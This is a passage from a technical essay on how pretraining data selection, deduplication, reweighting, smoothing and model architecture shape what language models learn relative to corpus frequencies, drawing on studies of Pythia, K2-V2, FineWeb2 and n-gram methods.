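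Long documents are also easier to lose. In the crawl that Foppiano studied, Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MiB (about a million bytes). The limit affected 23 percent of the PDFs, but those files held 63 percent of the text. A PDF that is missing its end is often unreadable, and two standard programs recovered only 1.4 and 11.4 percent of the text in the damaged files. A developer who used only the archive would have lost 55 to 62 percent of the collection's text. In March 2025 Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 MiB, which would still cut off files holding 30 percent of that text. Some developers download the damaged files again from the original sites, but for those who don't, much of the text in the longest documents has zero weight in training.

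### Which documents developers keep

Filters remove far more text than storage limits do. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes the filtering for a family of French and English models. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, using criteria such as factual reliability, grammar and usefulness to a general audience. A much smaller model learned to predict these labels and then scored the whole collection, reading at most the first 512 tokens of each document. Documents labeled "high" contained 1.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion English tokens. The developers then selected the top-scoring tenth of the documents, which contained 651 billion tokens.

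The final selection therefore left out about 86 percent of the English tokens. If such a filter rejected the hundred posts and kept the article, the target for A would fall from 95.2 percent to zero. Factual reliability was one of the criteria, so truth can influence the target through the weights, even though the loss doesn't measure it. But the influence is weak, because the classifier scores a document from its opening and cannot check its claims.

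Filters can also have unintended effects. Godey and colleagues found that popular quality classifiers give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, so filtering by those scores may increase the share of test questions in the training text. Their own filter selected for good writing rather than educational content, and models trained on the text it selected wrote more fluently but did worse on benchmarks.

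Developers also remove duplicates, partly because crawlers return to the same pages. The German academic corpus combines 26 crawls from 2012 to 2025. Idahl and colleagues extracted 786 million texts from its web pages, of which only 111 million were distinct. If they had kept every copy, an unchanged page that stayed online throughout could have counted 26 times as much as one that soon disappeared. The number of copies therefore depends partly on how long a page stayed online and how often it was crawled.

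Removing exact copies isn't enough, because many copies differ in a date or a menu. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-grams (sequences of 20 consecutive words). This test detects similar wording rather than a common origin, so a news agency's report that 500 newspapers reprint word for word may count once, while 500 retellings by readers in their own words count 500 times.

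If the hundred posts were all copies of a single message, the target for A would still be 95.2 percent without deduplication. If developers kept only one copy, A would occur once and B five times, and the target for A would fall to 16.7 percent.

### Which documents developers repeat

After removing duplicates, many developers put some of them back. The K2 Team started from 48.8 billion documents, most of them from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, and ended up with about 6.4 billion distinct web documents. For each document they recorded how many copies there had been, and they used this number to set its weight:

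| Copies found | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| More than 5, up to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The developers chose these weights by judgment and small experiments. They reasoned that a page that survives for years is probably worth reading. Under these weights, the hundred copied posts would have a total weight of 5, so A and B would each count five times and the target would be 50 percent.

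More copies may not indicate better text. The K2 Team found that groups of 1,000 or more near-duplicates usually consist of template text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, criticize the same weights for favoring the most copied pages, which they find are generally of lower quality. They instead measured the share of documents that their quality filters removed at each number of copies. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters removed an unusually large share both of pages that occurred once and of the most copied pages. They gave documents a weight of 10 if their number of copies had the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 if it had a removal rate above the overall average, and an intermediate weight otherwise. Models trained on the reweighted text generally did better on benchmarks than models trained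 on one copy of everything.

A disclaimer with 2,000 copies could thus count 2,000 times in a raw crawl, ten times in K2-V2 and once in FineWeb2. Web pages with more than 1,000 copies supply less than 0.01 percent of K2-V2's pretraining mix, so their weighting hardly affects the corpus as a whole. The weighting matters much more for moderately copied pages, because about half of the mix comes from web documents with at least two copies, or from versions of them with added questions and answers.

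K2-V2 also gives extra weight to pages that a quality filter selected, which contain about a fifth of the words in its web collection. The published word counts and mixture proportions imply that a word on these pages has roughly three and a half times the weight of a word on the other pages.

Kandpal and colleagues weighted the Common Pile by source. Mixing sources in proportion to size seemed a poor choice because patents, the second-largest source, use such peculiar language. The team trained a separate model on each of the larger sources, then raised the weights of sources whose models did well and lowered the others. They aimed to repeat no source more than six times in a run of 1 trillion tokens. They assumed that the small sources were of high quality and repeated those six times too. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better.

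Repeating the article six times and using the posts once would make the target for A in the original example 100/130, or 76.9 percent. Only relative weights affect the target, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged, although the model has more opportunity to memorize the text. When the developers trained a second model on 2 trillion tokens, they went through roughly the same mixture twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources.

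### Text that models write

Some of the occurrences come from model-written text. K2-V2's developers used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to write questions and answers about the selected web pages. They added these to the end of each page and trained on the extended pages alongside the originals. This material makes up about 16 percent of the pretraining mix. A claim on one of these pages can count once in the original, again in the extended copy, and several more times in the answers.

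Another language model checked 8,000 documents and judged that the pages fully supported more than 95 percent of the question-and-answer pairs. The developers also inspected pairs themselves and found that the weaker ones tended to be generic and sometimes contained invented answers. The invented answers have the same weight as the rest of the document, since the loss is computed the same way for human-written and model-written text. Kandpal and colleagues avoided model-written text altogether because the legal status of text from models trained on unlicensed material is unsettled.

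The share of such text often rises later in training. K2-V2's developers pretrained it on about 12 trillion tokens, then on another 2.7 trillion in which they relied more on synthetic text, including worked solutions to mathematical problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Those models trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of natural text, then on 100 billion tokens that combined the best of it with practice material such as mathematics problems and instructions, and then on 50 to 100 billion tokens with many long documents. All these stages use next-token prediction, but each has a different mixture of text and therefore a different target. No single set of mixture weights describes the whole run exactly.

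### Whose text the poll samples

The poll samples text that someone published, a crawler or archive collected, and developers kept and perhaps repeated. It doesn't count people. One person or program could have written all hundred posts, and a team of ten could have written the article. To give each person one vote, developers would have to divide the weight of each occurrence by the number of times its author had used the same context. They would need to know who wrote every document, and common privacy measures remove some of this information. The K2 Team, for example, replaced the usernames in chat logs with generic placeholders.

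Maximum-likelihood training counts each occurrence of a text, whether or not its source is independent of the others. If a hundred authors repeat a rumor they all read on the same site, their posts are a hundred occurrences but only one piece of evidence. Removing duplicates helps only where the authors also copied the wording. These repeats may be acceptable for estimating how often people write a phrase, since repeating a rumor is also a use of language, but anyone who takes agreement in the corpus as confirmation that a claim is true is counting the same evidence many times.

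Some groups of writers also publish far more than others. In the German academic corpus, ten web domains supply 36 percent of the tokens from web pages but only 5 percent of the pages. Idahl and colleagues warn against treating the corpus as a uniform sample of German academic institutions. The imbalance is greater for languages with little text online. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and Penedo and colleagues found that for 70 percent of them, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In those languages, the corpus frequencies mainly reflect how Bible translators and encyclopedia editors write, however many other people speak the language.

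## Contexts seen once, smoothing and generalization

The contexts in the examples so far, such as "the bridge opened in", were a few words long and occurred many times. But a model's context is everything before the next token in its block of training text, often thousands of tokens. A string that long almost never occurs twice unless someone copied it.

### How often contexts recur

The number of possible strings grows much faster than any corpus. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with Shakespeare, whose works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million two-word sequences and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, but only six different words or punctuation marks follow "It cannot be" in his works. They add that even the whole web is too small to give useful counts of entire sentences.

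Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how many token sequences in new text are missing from the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. The new text was Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete. The Pile lacked 5 percent of the two-token sequences, 98 percent of the ten-token sequences and nearly all of the 100-token sequences. The longest match with the Pile, averaged across positions, was 4.74 tokens. For the Pile's own held-out validation text, the average was 29.94 tokens, mostly because of duplicates: 2.4 percent of the validation documents, cut to 1,000 tokens, occurred in full in the training text.

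Most contexts in the training text occur only once. Izzo estimates that at most about 1 percent of contexts drawn at random from Pythia's training blocks are exceptions. Each block contains contexts of every length up to 2,048 tokens, and only the 20 or so shortest have much chance of recurring elsewhere with a different continuation.

For nearly all training contexts, the corpus conditional distribution gives a single token a probability of 1. This applies even to the question that appears ten times, with answers A seven times, B twice and C once, if different text precedes it each time. The ten occurrences are then ten different contexts, and the literal target gives a probability of 1 to A in seven of them, to B in two and to C in one. The distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is the target only when the context is the question alone.

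A new question has no corpus conditional distribution, because its count is zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. The training loss contains no term for such a context, so the model's answer to it doesn't affect the loss. Two models could reach the minimum of the loss and still answer every new question differently.

### Fitting the corpus and predicting new text

Izzo describes the corpus conditional distribution as a fully "memorized" model of the data. If we sampled text from it, the first few tokens would vary, since many documents share their opening words. Soon only one document would match the text so far, and the model would reproduce it to the end. The textbook's four-word model of Shakespeare did this on a small scale when it produced "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*.

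The best prediction for unseen text is the population distribution, not the corpus frequencies. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million-word corpus in which "Chinese" occurs 400 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate, 0.0004, is the probability that makes a count of 400 most likely, but the word may be much rarer in another corpus.

The difference is greatest for contexts that occur once in the corpus. Suppose that the population probabilities of A, B and C after some context are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the corpus contains this context once, followed by B. The table compares a model that has nearly memorized this occurrence with one that predicts the population probabilities.

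| Prediction for A, B, C | Loss on the training occurrence | Expected loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 0.01 | 3.71 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The memorizing model does far better on the corpus but far worse on new text. If it gave B a probability of exactly 1, its expected loss on new text would be infinite. If the context had instead occurred ten times, followed by A seven times, B twice and C once, a model that predicted those frequencies would have an expected loss on new text only 0.029 higher than that of the best possible prediction.

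Ordinary training doesn't fully produce the memorized model. When a run goes through its text only once, the model predicts each batch before training on it, so it can lower its loss only by learning things from earlier text that carry over to new text. Repeating documents weakens this protection against memorization. Izzo found that the Pythia models mostly don't overfit contexts that occur once or twice.

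### Borrowing from shorter contexts

People who built n-gram models faced this problem long before neural networks. If a corpus contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers", plain counts give the phrase, and any text containing it, a probability of zero. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from continuations that occurred after a context to those that did not.

Suppose a long context occurs twice in the corpus, both times followed by B. The last few words of that context occur much more often, and are followed by A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and other tokens 10 percent. How probable is B after the long context?

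Add-lambda smoothing adds a small number λ to every count, including the zeros. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the estimate is

p(x | context) = [count(context followed by x) + λ] / [count(context) + λV]

With λ = 1 and V = 50,000, B gets 3/50,002, or 0.006 percent, and nearly all the probability goes to tokens that never followed the context. A λ of 0.0001 raises B to 29 percent. But A still gets only 0.001 percent, the same as every other token that never followed the context, because the method ignores what followed the shorter context. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,446 words, in the corpus of restaurant questions, adding one to every count cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

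Backing off means dropping words from the start of the context until the rest occurs in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) did this with contexts of any length, using a version of the Pile without documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The median match was six tokens long. Long contexts improved prediction even though they are rare. The method gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for counts that used at most four preceding tokens.

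However, for more than half of the test tokens, the matching string had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct 75 percent of the time. Giving it a probability of 100 percent is therefore badly overconfident. In our example, backing off gives B 100 percent because the long context occurs in the corpus, so the evidence from the shorter context is ignored.

Interpolation uses both. It takes a weighted average of the estimates from the long and short contexts. With a weight of 0.3 on the long one,

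p(B) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

p(A) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

and other tokens share the remaining 0.07. B is now the most probable continuation, but only because of the weight. Below a weight of about 0.23, A would lead. Developers choose such weights by testing which ones best predict a held-out corpus, a body of text they kept out of the counts.

We can still read the 51 percent as a poll, but one in which some occurrences count more than others. If the short context occurs 1,000 times, including the two occurrences inside the long context, each of those two has a weight of 0.1507, about 215 times the weight of 0.0007 that each of the other 998 has.

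The training loss gives no reason to prefer any of these methods, since unsmoothed counts always fit the corpus at least as well. Izzo similarly argues that backing off has no principled connection to how a model is trained. Smoothing is justified by its results on new text.

### How neural networks share evidence

N-gram models can transfer evidence only between contexts that share identical words. If "the bridge opened in" is common in the corpus and "the viaduct opened in" is missing, a model that drops words from the start of the context is left with "opened in", which also follows words like "shop" and "film". A neural network instead represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Training on sentences about bridges therefore also changes its predictions about viaducts. How much evidence two contexts share depends on the architecture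 and the trained parameters, and no developer specifies it.

In the extreme case, a model must make the same prediction for two different contexts. Suppose one occurs 90 times, always followed by A, and the other 10 times, always followed by B. If q is the shared probability of A, the total loss is

−90 ln q − 10 ln (1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 90/q = 10/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. The best available prediction after both contexts is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. In the second context, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to B, the only token that ever followed that context. The average loss is 0.325, while separate predictions for the two contexts could bring it to zero.

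When two contexts share a prediction, the optimum depends on how often each context occurs, because the more common one has more weight. This was not the case when the model could set each prediction separately. If developers included the documents with the second context nine times, the optimal shared prediction would give each of the two tokens a probability of 0.5.

Real networks share some evidence between contexts, and limited capacity can force them to share more. Sharing helps when similar contexts have similar continuations. If "bridge" and "viaduct" each occur once, followed by different years, each year probably applies only to its own structure, but both occurrences are evidence that a year comes next.

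Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested when sharing information across contexts helps. They generated artificial languages in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols before it. In some languages, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, so one context provided no information about another, while in others all contexts' probabilities came from a shared set of parameters. They sampled 50,000 training strings from each language and compared transformers with counting methods, including add-lambda smoothing, and with a neural n-gram model, a simpler network that reads a fixed number of preceding symbols. The table gives the estimated KL divergence from the true language over whole strings, where lower is better.

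| Language | Symbols | Preceding symbols that matter | Counting methods | Transformer | Neural n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary probabilities | 8 | 5 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Arbitrary probabilities | 16 | 5 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Shared parameters | 16 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Shared parameters | 64 | 7 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Shared parameters | 256 | 11 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

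On the arbitrary languages, counting does best by a wide margin. Earlier theoretical work had proved that transformers can represent any n-gram model, so the transformer's difficulty here is in learning the probabilities from data. On the languages with shared parameters, counting is still slightly better than the transformer when the language is very small, because most contexts recur often enough for counting to work. As the contexts get longer and the vocabulary larger, most contexts become rare, and the transformer does much better than counting. The neural n-gram model does better still, probably because its structure matches that of the languages.

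Natural language is much closer to the languages with shared parameters, which helps explain why transformers predict it so well. But it also contains some nearly arbitrary facts, such as the year a particular bridge opened. A network that shares evidence between similar contexts may predict these facts less accurately than a table of counts.

The amount of training text also limits how much of a context a model can use. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies artificial languages with a tree-like grammar, in which the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. In a finite corpus, correlations between distant tokens can't be distinguished from sampling noise, so the model can use only the tokens within a certain range. In one of the grammars, doubling that range takes 64 times as much text. A deep network can use the correlations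 to infer the hidden structure from much less text than plain counting, which would need a corpus containing every possible sequence of the relevant length. Experiments with Shakespeare and Wikipedia supported the predicted relation between the length of the context and the amount of text at which the loss levels off. A model trained on more text can therefore distinguish contexts that a model trained on less text treats alike.

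Transformers may also learn something close to the old smoothing formulas. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave transformers prompts containing strings from an unfamiliar artificial language and asked for more strings in that language. Smoothed n-gram models computed from the strings in the prompt closely approximated the transformers' predictions. This result concerns counts within a prompt, however, and doesn't establish that transformers treat their training corpus the same way.

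### Which occurrences are alike?

If almost no context recurs exactly, every useful tally has to group contexts that differ in some way. Choosing the group is difficult, and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Of the ten attendees who are former boy scouts, nine paid, and of the three Canadians, two paid. Alfred is the only attendee who is both, so the group that fits him best contains nobody else. The probability that he did not pay is 99 percent if we group him with all attendees, 10 percent if we group him with the scouts and 33 percent if we group him with the Canadians.

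Like Alfred, a long context belongs to several groups, such as contexts that end in the same four words, contexts on the same subject or contexts in the same style, and each group may give a different distribution. The exact-match tally also groups contexts, since it treats identical strings as alike even if one comes from a legal opinion and the other from a joke.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that all probabilities, even supposedly objective ones, depend on such modeling choices. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably by looking up the rate for women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who used other categories could have given another figure. Höltgen also questions the common idea that statistics should recover a true data-generating distribution. If he is right, the population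 distribution behind a corpus is a convenient fiction. We can still check predictions against new text, for example by comparing the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of times the events occurred.

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that neural networks can solve the problem in certain cases by learning the right groups, because they can take many features into account without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert disagree. They describe training as a way of finding groups automatically, which leaves the problem in place, and they point out that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for individual cases. Izzo found this in language models too. Pythia models of the same size gave noticeably different next-token distributions after training on the same corpus in a different order and from different random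 starting values. The differences were smaller for larger models, but the corpus alone evidently doesn't determine the groups.

This threatens the idea that the model's output is a poll. If the model's architecture and training decide which occurrences count and how much, we could describe almost any output as a poll of some suitably weighted group. Calling it a poll would then not help us predict what the model will say.

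One reply is that the choice of group matters less as a context becomes more frequent. Suppose B follows every occurrence of a long context, and the weight on that context after n occurrences is n/(n + 4.67), which gives the earlier weight of 0.3 when n is 2. We can then compare two groups of related contexts, one in which B has a share of 30 percent and one in which it has 5 percent.

| Occurrences of the long context | Prediction for B if related contexts give 30% | Prediction for B if related contexts give 5% |
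|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 33.5% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| 200 | 98.4% | 97.8% |

If a context never occurs in the corpus, the prediction depends entirely on the grouping. If it occurs 200 times, the predictions from the two groupings differ by less than one percentage point. "Poll" therefore has a definite meaning for a frequent context, and we can count the continuations and check whether a model matches them. The model that is forced to share one prediction across contexts fails this check in the context that always precedes B, however we describe its internal grouping.

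Roth and Tolbert offer a second reply, which also covers rare cases. Suppose one model gives B 51 percent and another gives it 30 percent at 1,000 positions in new text, and B follows at 480 of them. The second model is too low by 18 percentage points on average, and raising its predictions there would reduce its squared error. They prove that repeating such corrections can bring two models to agree closely on nearly all cases, and that the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many features describe each case. The agreed prediction is still a forecast of new text, not a frequency counted in old text. The procedure also shows only which predictions are better on average, so it can't determine the correct probability for a single context that will never recur.

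Both replies help least with the questions people ask chatbots. A judge who asks what "physically restrained" means in a particular robbery is almost certainly using a prompt that no training document contains. The answer may draw on statutes, crime reports and novels, in proportions that nobody chose and that may change with the wording of the prompt. Waldon and colleagues found that small changes in wording can reverse a model's judgment about what a word means, and shifts in these proportions could be one reason.

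## How closely trained models match corpus frequencies

Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters with counts from their training corpus, the Pile. For each context, he used a search index of the corpus to count every continuation, gave the model the same string of tokens, and computed the total variation distance between the corpus distribution and the model's.

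Almost every context in the training text occurs only once, so a random sample would have been of little use. Izzo instead grouped strings by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by number of occurrences, from fewer than ten to more than a million. He drew roughly equal numbers from each combination that had enough strings, for a total of 83,963 contexts. For 20 percent of them, the distance between the model's prediction and the corpus frequencies is at most 0.0056, so moving at most 0.56 percentage points of probability would make the two match. The other 80 percent have larger distances, up to almost 1, the maximum.

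The 20 percent is a share of Izzo's sample, not of ordinary text, and it would have been different with another mix of context lengths and counts. About 43 percent of the sampled contexts occur at least 10,000 times, and only 17 percent occur fewer than ten times. The sample includes 1,886 strings of 64 tokens that each occur at least 10,000 times and are almost certainly boilerplate.

Agreement generally improves with model size and with training. The 12-billion-parameter model breaks the trend on average, but only because of one-token contexts. The developers also set the initial parameters of the two largest Pythia models incorrectly, which may have hurt their performance. Averages also hide how the distances are spread. Most distances are moderate for one-token contexts, but for 64-token contexts they cluster near 0 and near 1, so the model either reproduces the counts or misses them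 almost completely.

### Close matches and large misses

Izzo compared the tenth of the contexts with the smallest distances and the tenth with the largest. These are the medians for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Farthest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Occurrences in the Pile | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the corpus distribution | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0 |
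| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.001 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

The close matches are mostly templates, code and markup, which recur thousands of times and almost always continue the same way. But the model can also closely match contexts whose continuations vary. One piece of markup for table footnotes occurs 5.4 million times, and its corpus distribution has an entropy of 0.52, about the same as a 78 to 22 split between two tokens. The model's prediction has an entropy of 0.53 and a distance of only 0.01 from the corpus distribution.

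Most of the largest mismatches are in contexts that occur once or twice. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the corpus distribution gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. The model's prediction is about as spread out as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens. When only one token followed a context, the total variation distance is 1 minus the probability the model gives that token, so any sensible prediction here has a distance close to the maximum of 1. The mismatch is mostly due to noise in the count, and the model is probably closer than the count to the population distribution. Rare contexts with predictable continuations, such as numbered lists and programs' error reports, have smaller distances because the model has learned the format from similar text.

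Noise in the counts can't explain the misses on contexts that occur more than 10,000 times. In these contexts, the model's distance from the corpus distribution rises with that distribution's entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in the 12-billion-parameter model. One of the worst cases is the start of a Java line that declares a text variable, up to the variable's name. It occurs 14,151 times, and its continuations are as varied as about 310 equally common ones. With exactly 310 equally common continuations, frequencies from 14,151 occurrences would typically lie about 0.06 from the true distribution, but the model lies 0.79 from the corpus distribution.

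In all four of the worst cases that Izzo lists, the model's prediction is more spread out than the corpus counts. After an XML tag that opens a "type" field, the corpus has the equivalent of about 50 equally common continuations, while the model's prediction is spread over the equivalent of almost 1,000. Among frequent contexts with high entropy, predictions tend to be closer to the counts when the context is longer, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance.

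### What this means for contested questions

People have answered contested questions many times and in several ways, so such questions resemble these frequent, varied contexts. A model's near-perfect match on boilerplate is therefore not evidence that it reproduces how often each opinion on a contested question appears in the corpus.

But the result doesn't show that models get those shares badly wrong. Izzo's sample was not made up of opinion questions, and the four worst cases are fragments of code, markup and formatting. He chose them from contexts with an entropy of at least 3, equivalent to about 20 equally common continuations. A question answered A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% has an entropy of 0.80, much closer to that of the footnote markup, which the model fitted almost exactly.

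The total variation distance also doesn't show whether the answers keep their relative proportions. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08 and spreads the remaining 0.20 over tokens that never followed the question. The distance is 0.20, yet anyone who compares only the three answers recovers the 70, 20 and 10 percent exactly. If A alone lost the 0.20, the distance would be the same, but A's share among the three answers would fall to 62.5 percent. Anyone using a model as a poll would need to know which of these happens, and can't learn that from Izzo's distances.

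### Position and random seeds

Izzo tested several possible causes of the gap, including position, because the loss covers only contexts that start at the beginning of a training block. He made separate tallies for strings that start there, one token later, and 1,024 tokens later, in the middle of the block. The distances from all three tallies were nearly identical, across model sizes and throughout training. To check that the method could detect an effect of position, he trained a model for 1,000 steps on just two batches of text. That model fitted the strings at the start of the block much better than the shifted ones.

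Chance in training explains part of the gap, especially in small models. On average, two 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds differ more from each other than from the corpus counts. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the text. At the two larger sizes that Izzo compared, the models are closer to each other than to the counts, so their remaining errors are largely shared and averaging several models wouldn't remove them.

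Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked this agreement during training by comparing five seeds of each Pythia size from 14 million to 410 million parameters on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. In the first 16 steps, all the models give every token nearly the same probability. By step 256 they agree closely because they predict overall word frequencies and largely ignore the context. They then start using the context differently, and their predictions diverge until about step 2,000, although every model's loss keeps falling. After that, the larger models slowly converge again, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

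Models trained with different random seeds agree most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions differ more after training than before. Since the answer to a question usually depends on a noun, verb or adjective, answers sampled from one small model partly reflect its seed.

### The softmax bottleneck

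The final layer of the network might also prevent the model from matching corpus frequencies. The rest of the network summarizes the context as a list of numbers, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, each list has 2,560 numbers, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the model can't set every logit independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

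Suppose each list is a single number, and the tokens' numbers are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A is the most probable token if the context's number is positive, and C is if it is negative. No context can make B the most probable, whatever the corpus contains.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states the general condition using a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If the lists of numbers that represent contexts and tokens in the model are shorter than the rank minus 1, no training can make the model match the true probabilities in every context. The paper also hypothesizes that natural language has a high rank, which would make this limit a serious problem in practice.

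Izzo tested this by removing the rest of the network. He gave each of his roughly 84,000 contexts its own freely adjustable list of 2,560 numbers, and fitted these lists and the tokens' lists to the corpus frequencies. The result matched those frequencies much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, so the bottleneck accounts for little of the gap on these contexts. But a real model must handle far more contexts with the same token lists, and Izzo leaves open whether it could still fit them this well.

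Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, also conclude that the bottleneck limits models' expressiveness less than researchers had assumed. They prove that lists of two numbers are enough to give the most probable token after any context its correct probability, to any desired precision. They cite a proof by Basri and Jacobs that extends this result to distributions over several of the most probable tokens.

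Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow final layer harms the model during training. Each correction starts as one slope per token in the vocabulary, and training must compress these slopes into a few thousand numbers to adjust the earlier layers. In five model families, this step removed 95 to 99 percent of the correction's norm (its overall size). To test whether this matters, they trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the width of this bottleneck. The widest, with 4,096 numbers, needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest, with 32, reached after about 11 billion.

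They also built an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this rule almost perfectly, but with the largest vocabularies, training failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times or more on average. So a model may fail to match corpus frequencies that its final layer could express, because training does not reach the right parameters.

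### From word frequencies to longer patterns

The shift from word frequencies to context that Fehlauer and colleagues observed continues in smaller steps. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared over 1,400 versions of language models, most of them saved partway through training, with n-gram probabilities from the training corpora. The comparison covered about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had trained on. The models' predictions correlated best with single-word frequencies at first, then with the probabilities of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Transformers and two other kinds of network all followed this order. Larger models later moved further from the probabilities of short word sequences than smaller models did.

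Word frequency still has too much influence late in training. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' log-probabilities from word frequency, counts of five-word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context, and found that frequency had a separate effect. Models gave common words more probability than the five-word counts implied. Part of this may be sensible smoothing, because those counts are often unreliable. In a poll, however, an answer could still gain probability merely because it is a common word.

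*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses n-gram rules to describe a model's individual predictions. Each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard each of the last seven tokens, and its distribution comes from counting the tokens that follow matching strings in the corpus. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. That rule's most probable token matched the model's top choice in 79 percent of cases for a model trained on the children's stories in TinyStories and 68 percent for one trained on Wikipedia.

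These percentages are easy to overinterpret because Nguyen picked each rule from up to 378 candidates after seeing the model's prediction. A single fixed rule, backing off to the longest match of at most seven tokens, agreed with the model's top choice in only 57 percent of cases on TinyStories and 44 percent on Wikipedia. Agreement on the top token is also weak evidence that the rest of the distribution matches. Even with the best rule for each prediction, the average total variation distance from the model's distribution was about 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia.

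Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because his method gives no way to predict which one will fit. Later work removed the freedom to choose whichever rule fits. Izzo compares every prediction with one tally fixed in advance. Michaelov and colleagues apply the same weights to all words at a given stage of training, and the three factors still explain at least half of the variation in log-probabilities, except in the earliest steps.

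Another of Nguyen's experiments may help explain why models fit short, frequent contexts badly. During training, a short string nearly always has other text before it, which narrows down what comes next. A Java file, for instance, contains clues to the name of the next variable. When a test shows the model only the string, the correct prediction is an average over all the texts that contain it, which the model has rarely had to predict. Nguyen trained one transformer normally and another that could see only one token of context. The restricted model came much closer to the corpus frequencies of what follows each single token. If the missing text is the main cause, longer contexts should fit better. Izzo found that they do, but he suggests a different reason, that a longer input may let a transformer express more distributions.

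### Probability on the wrong continuations

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made a language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They trained new models on sentences sampled from the GPT-2 model, then compared the new models' probabilities for 500,000 further sentences with the true probabilities, computed from the GPT-2 model.

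The new models gave the sentences too little probability on average, as any imperfect model would, because the average shortfall in log-probability on text from the true distribution equals the KL divergence. The more informative finding is that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions in sentences, and found that the model gave heavily damaged ones too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences instead of 1 million reduced the shortfall on good sentences, but the shortfall leveled off above zero.

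Small errors at each token are enough to produce this pattern. If a model assigns 1 percent of its probability to impossible continuations at every step and otherwise keeps the right proportions, it assigns a correct 30-token sentence 74 percent of its true probability.

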